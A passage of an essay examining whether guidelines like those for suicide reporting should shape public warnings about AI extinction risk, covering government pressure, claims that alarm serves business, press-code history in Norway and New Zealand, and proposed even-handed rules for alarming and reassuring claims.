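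That conclusion may be right, but it rests mainly on timing. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026) points out that the notice named nobody, did not mention AI and affirmed people's First Amendment rights. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the laws concern people who act on behalf of a foreign government, company or individual. Someone who warns about AI on their own behalf doesn't become China's agent because China might like the message. But the threat of prosecution can discourage people even if the case would fail in court, particularly small groups with foreign donors and no lawyer.

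Republicans in Congress had raised the same suspicion in June. Klippenstein describes a letter in which Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on opposition to data centres, and complained that nobody in the alleged network had been charged. Cotton was asking for government action, though his letter concerned campaigns against data centres rather than forecasts of extinction.

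In these cases, the people who worried about frightening the public did not ask for restrictions, and the officials who threatened legal action talked about China rather than distress. Suppression of AI warnings on welfare grounds is therefore still a concern about the future, but a reasonable one, because an official who wanted a gentler justification could cite a published guideline and call a frank warning "unsafe" without proving that it had hurt anyone.

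AI safety advocates are also accused of censorship themselves. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks (2026) objects to a plan to place independent safety evaluators inside AI companies and expects it to bring in a new form of "censorship and control". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares the field of AI safety to the early "censorship industry". Neither discusses advice to writers, but an AI safety group that published such advice should expect a similar reaction.

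The warnings have reached the public easily so far. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), a sceptical column about how much attention they received, describes television channels racing to put Coxon on the air and attributes the sense of crisis to the volume of coverage.

### Whether alarm is good for business

Some critics think the people issuing the warnings are the powerful ones in this dispute. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) calls apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation, and says they terrorise the public. After sharing a sceptical thread about Coxon, Tenbarge received many messages from anxious people. Some couldn't see why a company would say its industry was working towards extinction.

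Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings can be sincere and still work as advertising. His explanation is that an investor who hears that a technology could end civilisation may conclude that it can also do office work. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public. Lennard, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), adds that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

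Serazio's version is the most careful because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. But none of these critics measures whether warnings raise sales or share prices, and warnings could also frighten customers or lead to costly regulation. Huang told CBS that the companies' real aim is relief from existing laws, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), which also notes how much Nvidia has gained from demand for AI. Both alarm and reassurance can be profitable, so a reader can't work out the size of the risk by asking who benefits.

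The commercial argument has some force against a company that advertises its products' power by describing how they might kill people, but much less against an independent researcher, or against Coxon, who resigned before he would have received his shares.

Critics such as Tenbarge don't silence anyone by asking for more care. They can't take down a post, and a company that frightens millions of people should expect criticism. It is also fair to ask more of companies than of independent authors, because a company can say what it will do about the danger and when it would stop, while a researcher can only tell readers what governments might do.

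### What journalists said about suicide guidelines

Journalists have raised similar objections to the advice on covering suicide. They say the public needs to know about suicide, that silence makes it more shameful, and that health officials shouldn't edit the news. *Mindset*, a guide by Canadian journalists, tells colleagues not to shy away from the subject, because taboos encourage myths.

Norway's old press code shows that messaging guidelines can discourage useful discussion. Its general rule against mentioning suicide covered far more than the dangerous details, so it also discouraged articles about prevention. The press revised the rule from 2006, asking journalists to be cautious and to avoid describing methods.

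New Zealand narrowed its law in a similar way. Newspapers there once needed a coroner's permission to report much more than the dead person's name and the fact that the death was self-inflicted. In 2014 the Law Commission recommended keeping a legal ban only where the evidence was strongest, mainly on reporting the method, and Parliament loosened the law in 2016. If lawmakers applied that standard to AI warnings, they would have nothing to ban, because the warnings don't describe a suicide method.

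Consulting journalists in Canada and Australia seems to have made them more willing to accept guidelines, though training and steady promotion could also have contributed. No study seems to have compared a jointly written guideline with an identical one that outsiders imposed. Joint drafting also lets reporters point out rules that would stop them from telling the truth.

### What a fair guideline for AI would need

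The drafters should include people who issue warnings, people who think the warnings are exaggerated, clinicians, reporters, and readers frightened by the warnings. The *#chatsafe* method, in which two separate panels must each approve an item, could work well. If AI sceptics and people who expect catastrophe each had a panel, neither could pass a rule that suited only its own side. AI companies could comment on drafts but shouldn't pay for the work or vote on it, since they have a financial interest in how frightened the public is.

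Every rule should apply equally to reassuring claims. Huang told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, which expresses as much certainty as anything in the posts he objects to. Drafters could test each rule on both warnings and reassurances.

| Rule | Alarming claim that needs changing | Reassuring claim that needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| Present a disputed forecast as your own view | "We are all going to die" | "AI will never kill anyone" |
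| Don't invent agreement among experts | "Everyone who understands AI expects extinction" | "No serious scientist is worried" |
| Say if you stand to gain | A company warns about its own product without mentioning its share sale | A chip maker dismisses the danger without mentioning its chips |
| Don't diagnose people who disagree | "If you're calm, you're in denial" | "If you're worried, you need therapy" |

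A guideline should also govern how authors express a conclusion, not which conclusion they reach. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% should both be able to follow every rule without changing their estimate. But even rules about style can favour one side. A rule against frightening images, for example, would restrict people who warn about AI much more than people who reassure the public.

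Researchers could check for this before anyone publishes the guideline. They could ask authors to revise their own articles according to the rules, randomly assign readers to the original or revised versions, and ask them how likely the author thinks a catastrophe is. If readers of the revised articles gave clearly lower estimates, the rules would have softened the forecast as well as the style. The researchers could also measure readers' hopelessness to see whether the revisions helped anyone.

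The guideline would start with little evidence, so it would need regular review, perhaps every two years. Its publishers should list the evidence for each rule, record the objections of people who voted against it, and drop any rule that proves useless in trials. Norway's journalists worked for years under a rule that was too broad, and a scheduled review might have revealed the problem sooner.

Finally, the guideline should remain voluntary and include a sentence such as "Nothing here is a reason to remove, hide or punish a warning about AI." That sentence couldn't bind a platform or a government, but if an official cited the guideline against an author, both the author and the guideline's writers could quote the sentence in reply.
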